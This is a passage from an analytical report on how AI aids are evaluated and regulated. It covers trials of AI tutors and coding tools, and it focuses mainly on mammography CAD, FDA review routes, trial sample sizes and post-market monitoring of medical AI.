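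|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | +0.26 | 60th percentile | 69% of students reached the target of 12 hours |
| Tennessee | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd to 53rd | The median student sent it messages on a third of practice days |
| Maryland | −0.37 (same-course classes) | 36th | About 15% ever used it |

The amount of use explains much of the difference between the first two trials. Teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the tutor, while students in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help and messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, so the practice itself may account for all of them. The trial could not test this directly because it had no group that used Khan Academy without the tutor.

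In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, calls a higher estimate of 0.14 standard deviations the number to "anchor on". This is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, but a school deciding whether to adopt the program also needs the average effect for everyone assigned to it.

The Sierra Leone result is impressive, but Google's description of it as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress implies that students there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The trial tested a package that included teacher training and lesson planning as well as Gemini. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained most, so the tutor may widen gaps within a class.

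The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that a tool used by only 15% of students cannot plausibly have lowered grades so much. If it affected only those students, their grades would have had to fall by about two standard deviations or more, enough to move a middle-ranked student to the bottom 2% of the class. The two groups of instructors may have differed in some other way, which is quite possible with only 30 instructors. The estimate for all courses was smaller (−0.29) and not statistically significant.

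The assistant also did little tutoring. It gave direct answers unless the instructor turned on a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues classified 74% of students' requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% as seeking feedback on the student's own work.

A larger university trial had the opposite result. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, invited instructors to design their own AI tools for classes totaling 7,200 students. Scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students took without AI. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their classes. These exams were also a better outcome measure than course grades, which can include homework and participation and so may change even if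 students' knowledge does not. But the uncertainty range for whole classes runs from 0.02 to 0.51, and the trial could not determine which of the 33 types of tool worked.

Students' opinions of the AI tools were a poor guide in that trial. Sixteen times as many students said the tools had improved their course as said they had made it worse, yet course evaluations were no higher than in the control classes. Saving teachers' time does not guarantee better learning either. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI use in teaching undermined learning and left students less motivated.

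### More code than finished software

Software is the clearest case of a surrogate measure growing faster than the outcome it stands for. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when AI use was less widespread. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, which are recorded batches of code changes. They also worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

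The gap was even wider for agents that write code alongside the developer. Lines of code rose by 741%, requests to merge changes by 65% and releases by 20%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for more human effort. If the amount of code, C, and the human effort at the next stage, H, both start at 1 and have equal weight, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Raising C alone to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%, and no amount of additional code would raise it by more than 26%.

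The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and they may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. Matching and tests on non-AI tools reduce this problem but cannot rule it out. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure for releases includes no contribution from fully autonomous agents, because these agents cannot release software directly. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit could lie.

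*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Because the experiments were randomised, they are good evidence that the assistant increased task completion, but they do not establish whether anyone received better software.

### Where the comparison with CAD breaks down

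CAD performed a single task, so researchers knew which outcomes to measure. A general assistant may help with a rash in one visit and a drug interaction in the next. Agweyu and colleagues describe the choice of a main outcome for such a tool as an open question. A measure specific to one disease misses most of what the tool does, while a general outcome such as death is too rare in primary care to be useful.

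A general assistant usually has no equivalent of CAD's label, which defined correct use even if radiologists did not always follow it. The Maryland assistant could give students answers or guide them towards answers, depending on a setting that most instructors did not change.

The software also changes faster. The Los Angeles scribe trial and the Penda trial each appeared about 11 months after the last patient visit. During the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that the chat window opened automatically from January 2026. It redesigned the tutor after the trial because students had not been asking for help. CAD's defenders also complained that studies tested old versions. The complaint is stronger for language models because they have improved so quickly, but it does not excuse the absence of evidence. A better model will not help students who never open it, and re-testing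 after updates is a problem for every kind of aid.

Users' freedom to choose also makes an assistant's effects harder to measure. People who choose to use one often differ from those who do not, as did the women who paid for RadNet's AI reading. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona study in which middle-school students who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. The more frequent users may simply have been more motivated. The control group can also use AI, since a student in a control class can open ChatGPT at home, whereas radiologists in a clinic without CAD had no marks to look at. A trial then measures the effect of adding one more assistant, which may be much smaller than the effect of having any at all.

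CAD researchers could learn from cancer registries what radiologists had missed. Most uses of assistants have no such record. Nobody keeps a register of wrong statements in medical notes or of bad advice that people followed at home. Education is a partial exception because students sit exams whether or not they use AI, so Li and colleagues could compare each class's results with those of earlier years.

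### The case for skipping a trial

Many uses of assistants seem too minor to need a trial. If a scribe drafts a bad note, the doctor can correct it, and a clinic that dislikes the product can stop using it. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient to run, far less than a trial with the more than 100,000 patients needed to detect a modest effect on rare outcomes. Exhausted doctors would also go without help while the trial ran. These arguments are convincing for tasks such as rewording a letter, where the user can see at once whether the result is good.

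Users' experience with a tool is weaker evidence when they cannot easily see its errors. Suppose a doctor uses an AI scribe for 1,000 visits a year, and one note in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that the doctor overlooks. Each doctor would sign about one such note a year and have no reason to distrust the product, while a health system with 1,000 doctors would accumulate about 1,000. At that rate, the Los Angeles trial would have included about 15 such notes, and it might have counted none because it relied on doctors to report errors.

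The argument also depends on people checking the output, and the experiments with CAD and later imaging aids give reason to doubt that they will. A doctor who has signed hundreds of accurate notes may check the next one less carefully. A tool's purpose can also change. If an AI scribe starts suggesting diagnoses, for instance, it may become subject to regulation.

Even a harmless tool can waste money, as CAD did if it brought no benefit. A trial can be small and quick when the outcome is common. The Los Angeles researchers found in two months, with 238 doctors, that one scribe saved time and the other had no clear effect. An organisation that introduces an assistant in stages can choose the order at random, as the Wisconsin researchers did, and get a comparison group at little extra cost.

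The University of Maryland asked for a trial of the assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. The assistant's effect on grades is still disputed, but the university learned that about 85% of students with access never used it.

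## What must be shown before sale or payment, 2012 to 2026

American manufacturers of mammography CAD must now show that readers do better with their software, which the FDA did not require of the first three systems. They still do not have to show that patients benefit. A trial that could show this would need several hundred thousand women and about five years, so it matters who has to run one and when. CAD's history suggests that it is better to require such evidence before payment than before sale.

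### The 2012 guidance on reader studies

The FDA drafted guidance on CAD studies in 2009, after the first unfavourable results from ordinary practice, and issued it in July 2012 as *Clinical Performance Assessment*. It describes three study designs. A field test, such as a randomised trial, follows the device in clinical use. A reader study uses stored cases with a larger share of disease than usual. A stress test also includes more cases that are hard to read. The FDA accepted that a field test "may not be practical" for a rare disease because it could need too many patients, and called the enriched reader study "a possible surrogate for a field test". A manufacturer could therefore measure accuracy on a test set instead of patients' health in ordinary practice.

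In the most efficient reader study design, every reader judges every case both with and without CAD. If this takes two sessions, the FDA recommended at least four weeks between them so that readers forget the images. It preferred a main measure based on the ROC curve, such as AUC, with sensitivity and specificity reported alongside. Such a measure does not improve if an aid only makes readers recall more women.

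The advice addressed several weaknesses of the 1998 to 2002 approval studies. The FDA now generally wanted a comparison with readers working without CAD. It discouraged manufacturers from testing new versions on old test cases, as R2 had done with ImageChecker. It also warned of the second-look problem and suggested withholding the marks in a random share of cases, as Gilbert and colleagues had done in CADET II.

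Other problems cannot be fixed this way. The FDA noted that readers may behave differently in a test because they notice how many cancers it contains or because no patient depends on their answers. It could order another study after premarket approval, but decided case by case whether to do so.

A reader study of this kind could have exposed CAD's weakness before it went on sale. Taylor's experiment, which found no significant benefit from ImageChecker, used only 180 mammograms. But a manufacturer chooses its own readers and cases, and other teams found small gains, so a study in 1998 might instead have favoured CAD.

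### The lighter route from 2020

In January 2020 the FDA moved mammography CAD from premarket approval to 510(k) clearance, along with software that marks breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules and tooth decay. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, had described the proposal in 2018 as part of an effort to balance the data collected before and after sale.

The new rules set "special controls", which are binding conditions for a type of device. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) requires manufacturers to submit test results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". The results must use measures of diagnostic accuracy, such as sensitivity or an ROC curve. The label must describe how to read images with the device and when it may fail. The controls do not mention interval cancers, stage at diagnosis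 or deaths.

One commenter asked the FDA to require data from clinical use where necessary, periodic retraining of clinicians and a quality assurance process. The FDA refused all three. It said that in nearly 20 years of regulating these devices it had not required studies after approval and had seen no sign that they were necessary. Nobody had reported a problem with one of these devices in ten years. The only recall concerned a device that its manufacturer had distributed without approval.

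The lack of reports is weak evidence, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct mark, or relaxes because the software has marked nothing, sees no malfunction to report. The order does not mention the registry studies of 2011, 2013 and 2015, which contained the warning signs. The statement about past studies is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's approval, in February 1999, of a protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker.

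CAD moved to a less demanding route to market, and its manufacturers took on no new duty to study it afterwards. The 2012 guidance had a section on plans for studies after approval. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's version of that advice for 510(k) submissions, has no such section, although the FDA kept its general power to order surveillance of a device.

### Exemptions from review in 2026

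In 2016 Congress decided that software supporting a health professional's decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), so mammography software remains a device. Professionals must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). This allows them to check the recommendation, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that busy professionals will always do so.

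In January 2026, new guidance relaxed the FDA's reading of these conditions. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it did not define. National Law Review reports that the FDA also stopped treating software as a device just because it is used in time-critical decisions. This change could matter for hospital alerts, although they must still meet the other conditions. A day later, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

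The agency was stricter about imaging. The software company Harrison.ai had asked it to exempt several types of radiology AI from new 510(k) reviews. Under the proposal, described in Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a manufacturer with an earlier clearance could have followed requirements for studies after sale instead. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that prospective trials of such software were still rare and that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes.

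The FDA refused the request on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had examined every device cleared under one CAD product code over several years. It had put each application on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from manufacturers with an earlier authorisation. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when software gets worse, because they often cannot tell a correct mark on a mammogram from a false one without a biopsy.

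This last argument is right, and it undermines the FDA's 2020 reasoning. If radiologists cannot see the errors, ten years without a report is little evidence of how well the software worked.

### European and British rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, which an independent "notified body" reviews for all but the lowest-risk software. The Regulation defines clinical benefit by outcomes that matter to patients, but it counts diagnostic outcomes among them, so software can qualify by improving accuracy. This helps explain why Antonissen and colleagues found so little evidence of benefits beyond accuracy for products on sale in Europe. Manufacturers must also plan for clinical follow-up after sale, which American CAD makers have no general duty to do.

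The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical software that needs a notified body's review. These duties cover training data, documentation and human oversight, and specifically mention automation bias. None requires evidence that the software improves health. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

In Britain, a manufacturer that satisfies the device rules can sell its screening software, but the UK National Screening Committee, an expert body, advises ministers on whether a national programme should use it. The Warwick review of 2021 informed that process, and EDITH is meant to supply the evidence the review found missing. This arrangement depends on having a single national programme that can delay adoption. American clinics decide separately what to buy, so the nearest equivalent there is insurers, especially Medicare.

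### The argument for outcome evidence

In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, Elmore and Lee (2022) drew four lessons from CAD. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* summarises them.

- Software and reader affect each other in complex ways, so researchers should study how and when to show the output, ideally in routine clinical work.
- Payment should depend on better outcomes for patients. In mammography, that would mean finding more invasive cancers with a poor outlook and having fewer interval cancers.
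- The FDA should change its clearance process to allow continuing evaluation, for instance on new collections of images that keep up with changes in practice.
- Legislators should settle who is liable when a doctor using AI misses a cancer.

Liability is separate from evidence but affects adoption, since fear of lawsuits was one reason clinics wanted CAD. The other three lessons support a four-premise argument for outcome evidence.

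1. Accuracy in a test does not establish that patients benefit.
2. Doctors and clinics cannot see for themselves whether an aid helps.
3. An aid in wide use is hard to study and hard to give up.
4. Adopting a useless aid does more harm than waiting for evidence about a useful one.

CAD's history strongly supports the first premise. ImageChecker did well when tested alone but barely helped the readers in Taylor's experiment, and even a real gain in sensitivity may come from detecting harmless DCIS. Elmore and Lee add that a manufacturer can get clearance by showing its product is no worse than existing technology such as CAD, which is little reassurance if CAD brought no benefit.

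The evidence that users cannot judge an aid from experience is almost as strong. Radiologists using CAD might read for months without it marking a cancer they had missed. Clinics may also want to believe that the product works. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* reports that radiologists feel pressure to use and promote AI that population studies have not yet supported.

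An aid is hard to give up once adopted. Medicare paid a separate fee for CAD until 2017, ten years after Fenton and colleagues published unfavourable results. As CAD spread, clinics without it also became harder to find for comparison. By contrast, Epic replaced its sepsis model a year after the first thorough outside test, although many hospitals kept the old one.

The main dispute is whether waiting for outcome evidence does less harm than adopting an aid without it. That depends on how likely the aid is to work, how much good it would do and how long the evidence would take to gather.

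### How many women a trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the number of women needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the aid and p₂ is the rate with it. The factor 7.85 gives the trial 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Suppose an aid lowers interval cancers from 2.0 to 1.6 per 1,000 women. The term in square brackets is about 0.00359 and the squared difference is 0.00000016, so each group needs about 176,000 women.

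| Difference the trial should detect | Women in each group |
|---|---|
| Interval cancers down from 2.0 to 1.6 per 1,000 | about 176,000 |
| Interval cancers down from 2.0 to 1.8 per 1,000 | about 744,000 |
| Interval cancers down from 0.8 to 0.64 per 1,000 | about 441,000 |
| Recall rate up from 8% to 9% | about 12,200 |
| Recall rate up from 10% to 13% | about 1,800 |

The rate of 0.8 is close to what Lehman and colleagues found in the United States, where many women attend every year. An American trial would therefore need about 880,000 women in all to detect a 20% fall in that rate. The planned size of EDITH is about 230,000 women in each group, which is enough to detect a fall of that size at British screening intervals.

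A reader study needs only a few hundred cases because many of them are cancers and many readers judge each one. In Taylor's experiment, 50 readers made about 3,000 decisions with CAD on 60 cancers. At one cancer per 200 women, a clinic would have to screen 600,000 women to encounter 3,000 cancers. But researchers learn much less from 50 opinions on one cancer than from one opinion on each of 50 cancers, and none of these opinions shows what happens to a patient.

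The table also shows that harm can be detected much sooner than benefit. The rise in recalls at Fenton's seven clinics was large enough that one busy clinic could have detected it within a year by using CAD on a random half of its mammograms.

### Objections to waiting

Outcome trials are slow. MASAI's full results on interval cancers took about five years, and EDITH's cannot come before late 2032. Nothing can shorten the wait for interval cancers to appear, though trials can report recalls and detected cancers much sooner.

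The software may also have changed by the time the results arrive. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) calls a study before sale "a snapshot" of one version in one group of patients. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, but the point is fair, since Vara's software changed ten times in under two years during PRAIM. The objection is not decisive, because not every update needs a new trial. A trial usually tests a way of working, such as replacing the second reader, and the manufacturer can then check on stored images whether an update does at least as well. Those images must include interval cancers, on which a newer version of Transpara did no better than the old one.

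The most serious objection is that people die while a useful tool awaits approval. By the National Cancer Institute's figures, an aid that averted 5% more deaths than screening already does would save about one more life for every 33,000 mammograms. In a country that reads 25 million mammograms a year, each year of delay would mean about 750 more deaths. If the aid only raised false alarms by 11 per 1,000, the increase Fenton and colleagues estimated for CAD in 2011, using it everywhere would frighten about 275,000 more healthy women a year.

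People will weigh those two harms differently, and many would accept the false alarms for even a modest chance of saving 750 lives. But the figure of 750 assumes that deaths fall in proportion to additional detections, which nobody had shown for CAD. The objection is stronger for today's software because, given the MASAI results, a benefit is much more likely than it was for CAD in 1998. It is weaker against a trial than against a ban, since half the women in a trial get the aid at once.

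Small firms may be unable to pay for the evidence, and Innolitics argues that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Suppose it costs $50 to enrol a woman and trace her in a cancer registry. An American trial with 880,000 women would then cost $44 million, four times what R2 raised from investors in May 1998. R2 could hardly have paid that before its first American sale. Medicare could have paid it, since at its 2003 fee it would have spent $82 million on CAD in 2008 alone. Cost is therefore a strong objection to requiring an outcome trial before sale, but a much weaker one to requiring it before general payment. Swedish charities and public bodies paid for MASAI, so the manufacturer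 need not bear any of the cost.

### Provisional approval, conditional payment and gradual rollout

There are several options between requiring full proof and requiring none. The dates below are estimates of when each option could have exposed CAD's problems if American authorities had used it from the start. The increase in recalls actually became widely known in 2007, and the largest study to find no benefit on digital images appeared in 2015.

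| Middle course | Rise in false alarms | Lack of a clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional approval for five years from 1998 | about 2000 | about 2004, if someone paid for the trial |
| Medicare payment from 2001 only within a randomised study | 2002 | about 2005 |
| Installation in random order from 2001 | 2002 or 2003 | about 2005, with less certainty |
| Evidence scaled to risk and independence | probably missed | probably missed |

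Under provisional approval, a manufacturer could sell its product for a fixed period but would lose permission if it did not produce the evidence by the end. R2 would have struggled to meet such a deadline because only about 100 ImageChecker systems were in service by May 2000 and the company had no insurance income to pay for a trial. Regulators also find it awkward to withdraw a product that doctors like and that has caused no visible accident. The main advantage is that the FDA could have insisted on an early count of recalls, which would have needed only a few clinics.

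Elmore and Lee favour "coverage with evidence development", in which an insurer pays for a technology only while its users collect evidence, and reviews the results periodically. If Medicare had paid for CAD in 2001 only at clinics that hid the marks on a random half of their mammograms and sent their results to a registry, about 150 clinics with 6,000 women each could have enrolled enough women in a year. R2 had already installed about 200 systems by June 2001. After follow-up and record linkage, results on interval cancers could have been available in about 2005, 12 years before the separate fee ended.

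Random assignment is essential to this plan. If Medicare had only collected records from clinics that chose to buy CAD, people would have argued about differences between clinics, as they did over Fenton's study. Congress would also have had to support the plan, but it instead ordered payment without conditions. Congress may face a similar choice again. AuntMinnie's *Senators introduce medical AI reimbursement bill* describes the Health Tech Investment Act, a Senate bill whose supporters want payment for AI devices to increase their adoption.

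A gradual rollout in random order, like the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes, removes the need to hide the marks, because clinics still waiting for the aid serve as the comparison group. This design suits aids that a health system will introduce anyway. But it needs more women than a trial that randomises individual mammograms, because clinics differ. The comparison also ends once every clinic has the aid.

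Medicare could also have started paying for CAD in some regions before others, but that would have measured the effect of payment more than the effect of the software. Even by 2003, radiologists used CAD on only 27% of Medicare screening mammograms. If CAD had cut interval cancers by 20% where they used it, the rate across a paid region would have fallen by about 5%, and a trial would have needed roughly 14 times as many women to detect that as to detect a 20% fall.

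### Evidence scaled to risk and independence

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics, the paper places each function on a grid by how independently the software acts, from giving information to treating patients without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Devices higher on the grid would need stronger evidence, and the options range from tests on past patients' data to a prospective trial. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

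Requiring more evidence for aids that act more independently makes sense for limiting harm, because their errors can do more damage. Software that replaces a radiologist needs better evidence than software that rewords a letter. But an aid's independence indicates very little about whether it is worth having. The same approach would probably have let CAD through, because CAD only drew attention to parts of an image and the radiologist made every decision. Participants in the FDA's 1996 workshop had already argued for a lower standard on those grounds.

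The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes. Innolitics welcomes the idea because it would save manufacturers money while giving the FDA more evidence. Its success with CAD would have depended on what the manufacturer had to monitor. The options in the paper include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of the output and watching for changes in performance over time. CAD could have passed such checks for years, because the software kept marking most cancers. Its problems appeared only when researchers counted the women recalled and the cancers found or missed.

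## What is measured after an aid is in use, 1999 to 2026

The FDA required R2 to carry out a clinical study of ImageChecker after approving it, and the agency had the final results by August 2002. Neither the FDA nor R2 appears to have published them. Malfunction reports are the usual source of warnings about a device on the market, but they cannot reveal that an aid is working as designed without helping anyone. A clinic that counts its own recalls can detect a large rise in false alarms within months, but it would need most of a century to detect a small fall in sensitivity, so clinics have to pool their results.

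### ImageChecker's post-approval study

R2 sent the FDA a study protocol on 16 December 1998, and the agency accepted it eight weeks later. The entry in beudamed's copy of the record does not include what R2 was to measure, the number of women or the deadline. The FDA's press paper on the approval had not mentioned that a study was still to come.

*Condition of Approval Studies as a Postmarket Tool* (Brown, Bezabeh and Duggirala, 2005), an internal FDA review, checked whether manufacturers had done the clinical studies the agency had required. Between 1998 and 2000, the FDA approved 127 devices by its strictest route and required such a study for 45 of them, including ImageChecker. Staff found ImageChecker's final results on file, and the agency's lead reviewer for the device confirmed that all the results had arrived. The review did not examine the findings or quality of any of the studies,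 including ImageChecker's.

Whatever R2 measured, the study was probably too small to show a modest change in sensitivity. About 100 ImageChecker systems were in service in May 2000. If each had processed mammograms from 6,000 women in a year, the study would have included about 3,000 cancers. Detecting a two-percentage-point change in sensitivity takes about 4,700 cancers read with the aid and another 4,700 read without it. However, it would have been easy to count recalls and the cancers that radiologists found only after seeing the aid's marks.

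The software also changed around the time of the study. The FDA approved a version with fewer false marks in January 1999, according to beudamed, and another in April 2000. The results may therefore come from a version that R2 no longer sold.

Four of the 45 studies led to changes in a device's labelling, but Brown and colleagues do not name the devices. ImageChecker's efficacy claim changed in February 2002, but the new figure very likely came from the old films used for approval, so the study probably did not prompt the change.

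In 2020, the FDA stated that it had not required studies of CAD devices after approval. It may have meant a narrower kind of study, or perhaps nobody there remembered this study. About 40% of the lead reviewers in the 2005 review had left the agency or moved to other work, and the FDA had no formal system for tracking the studies.

ImageChecker was one of the better cases. Staff could find no file for 26 of the 45 studies. Reviewers knew of 11 studies whose final results were due, but the FDA had received complete results for only five. According to Fontanazza (2005), manufacturers questioned these findings but agreed that the system needed improvement. The FDA transferred the work to the office that monitors devices on the market and set up electronic tracking.

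In February 2004, the agency's outside advisers still recommended that R2 be required to study the clinical efficacy of its lung CAD after approval, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2 CAD Panel Conditions*. By August 2026, the FDA's list of post-approval studies had two entries under radiology, both for radioactive beads used as a treatment. Mammography CAD now reaches the market through the less demanding 510(k) route, so it no longer comes with a requirement for such studies.

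### Why a useless aid produces no reports

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and 50 of them have cancer. Its radiologists find 43 of the cancers with or without CAD, but they recall 1,010 women without it and 1,320 with it.

The seven women whose cancers the radiologists miss would have had the same result without the software, so nobody can blame it for the delay. The 310 additional women learn from further tests that they are healthy. The label had warned that some marks would be false. The software ran correctly on all 10,000 examinations, so the clinic has no malfunction to report. The harm is visible only by comparing the recall rate with what it would have been without CAD.

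Studies of product recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a faulty device, have the same limitation. They can show how often software crashes, attaches results to the wrong patient or miscalculates a measurement. But a manufacturer has no reason to recall a product just because detection rates stayed the same after clinics bought it.

### What one clinic can detect

In *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), the manual for the digital version, R2's successor Hologic advised each facility and radiologist to "carefully monitor the results that the software has on their practice". How much a clinic can learn from this monitoring depends on what the clinic counts.

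The earlier formula for trial sizes also works for comparing the periods before and after an aid is introduced. For a rise in the recall rate from 10.1% to 13.2%, as at Fenton's seven clinics, the term in square brackets is 0.205 and the squared difference is 0.00096. A clinic that does 10,000 screens a year would need about 1,700 in each period, or two months of screening, to detect this rise.

For a fall in sensitivity from 87% to 85%, the bracket is 0.241 and the squared difference is 0.0004. That gives about 4,700 cases, counting only women with cancer. The clinic sees 50 of them a year, so each period would have to last about 94 years.

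| Change to detect | Number needed in each period | Time in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate up from 10.1% to 13.2% | about 1,700 screens | 2 months |
| Recall rate up from 8% to 9% | about 12,200 screens | 15 months |
| Biopsies up from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 | about 29,700 screens | 3 years |
| Positive predictive value down from 4.1% to 3.2% | about 6,800 recalls | 6 years |
| Cancers found up by 10%, from 4.2 per 1,000 | about 391,000 screens | 39 years |
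| Interval cancers down from 0.8 to 0.64 per 1,000 | about 441,000 screens | 44 years |
| Sensitivity down from 87% to 85% | about 4,700 cancers | 94 years |

A clinic can therefore monitor recalls on its own and, given more time, biopsies. It needs a pooled registry to monitor sensitivity, interval cancers and small changes in detection. Even with five years of data from each period, the smallest fall in sensitivity a clinic could reliably detect on its own is from 87% to about 77.5%.

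Large practices would also struggle to detect the two-point fall. Nine radiologists in San Francisco used ImageChecker on 105,336 screening mammograms in 46 months, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*. At that volume, and with five cancers per 1,000 women, they would need about 34 years in each period to detect it. They also used two versions of the software during those 46 months.

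A practice can detect a large gain sooner, but its cause may be hard to establish. The manufacturer iCAD (2023) compared the two years before and after nine breast radiologists began using its software for tomosynthesis. The detection rate rose from 5.77 to 7.08 per 1,000 women (uncertainty range for the increase, 0.33 to 2.29). But the total cancer rate, apparently including cancers the radiologists missed, also rose, from about 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. Either the women in the later period were at higher risk, or the software found cancers that would otherwise have appeared later or never.

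The same doubt applies to a rise in recalls. Radiologists in the ROSE-2 study of Second Look recommended further tests more often than in the preceding months, even before they saw the software's marks. A clinic that saw such a rise after installing CAD would know within months that something had changed, but not whether the software was responsible.

### Ways to monitor an aid

Hospitals can choose from several methods, and each one leaves something out.

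| Method | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the software processes current cases but nobody sees the output | Whether it works with local equipment, and how many cases it flags | How people respond to the output |
| Local validation: the hospital tests the software on stored cases with known results | Its accuracy on the hospital's own patients | How people respond, and rare failures |
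| Tracking inputs and outputs | A sudden change in the images or the number of marks | An aid that was useless from the start |
| Logs of accepted and rejected advice | How often users follow the software | Whether they were right to do so |
| Periods without the aid | Its effect on common results such as recalls | Its effect on rare outcomes |
| Linkage to later diagnoses | Cancers that readers missed | Recent problems, because the results arrive late |

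Local validation on one year's 50 cancers gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the software marks 85% of them, its true sensitivity could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. With five years of stored cancers, the margin shrinks to about four points. An estimate that precise is enough to reject very poor software, as an outside team's test of the Epic Sepsis Model showed for hospital alerts. ImageChecker would probably have passed such a test, because it marked most cancers.

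Logs of accepted advice miss one form of automation bias. When a reader notices something doubtful but lets it go because the software has not marked it, there is no advice to log. The clinic can close part of this gap by having readers record their decision before they see the output. It can then identify the recalls that the marks added and count the cancers among them. If the marks add 50 recalls a year and those recalls reveal no cancer for two years, the clinic has good reason to doubt that the aid is worth using. This method does not work for concurrent reading, and readers may be less careful in their first decision if they know help is coming.

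Withholding the aid at random is the best way to find out whether it caused a change. A clinic that hid the output for half its examinations could detect the rise in recalls from 10.1% to 13.2% after about 3,400 examinations, or four months. Hiding it for only one in ten would require about 8,500 examinations, or ten months. Such a comparison costs little, but patients may object to it once trials have shown that the aid helps. It may also overstate the aid's benefit if readers have come to depend on the aid, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested.

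### Drift and updates approved in advance

Software can become less accurate even if nobody alters it. A clinic may buy a new mammography machine, or begin to screen younger women, and the images will then differ from those the developers used. This loss of accuracy, called performance drift, was the main concern of a request for public comment that the FDA issued in 2025, after its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2024. 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff, reports that the agency named changes in clinical practice as one cause.

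Some drift is easy to notice. Suppose the software flags 3% of examinations, and after a change of machine it flags 6%. The clinic in the example would need about 750 examinations on each machine to detect the difference, which is less than a month's work. But if the software flags as many women as before and more of them wrongly, the clinic will not see the drift in the total. An increase in flags can also be correct, for instance if a clinic starts to take higher-risk patients.

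The FDA asked which signs should trigger a closer look, which data to use and how people's interaction with the software affects the results, according to In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Comments were due by 1 December. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* notes that the questions also covered the timeframe for measurement and the use of human experts to review output. These questions could lead to useful rules, but the request imposed no duties. The special controls for mammography CAD, set out in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, still cover only labelling and pre-sale tests.

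Monitoring for drift also doesn't test whether the aid was worth using in the first place. If CAD brought no benefit when a clinic installed it and none five years later, its performance had not drifted.

Sometimes the settings change instead of the software or the patients. Hologic's manual describes three thresholds, with averages of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 false marks per case. In a clinic with 10,000 screens a year, moving from the 1.0 setting to the 2.0 setting would add about 10,000 false marks. The software's sensitivity would rise from 83% to 90% for masses and from 95% to 97% for calcifications. If two-thirds of the clinic's 50 cancers are masses, the software would mark two or three more cancers, most of which radiologists would have found anyway. Two clinics with the same product could show their radiologists quite different numbers of marks, so any comparison has to record the settings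 as well as the software version.

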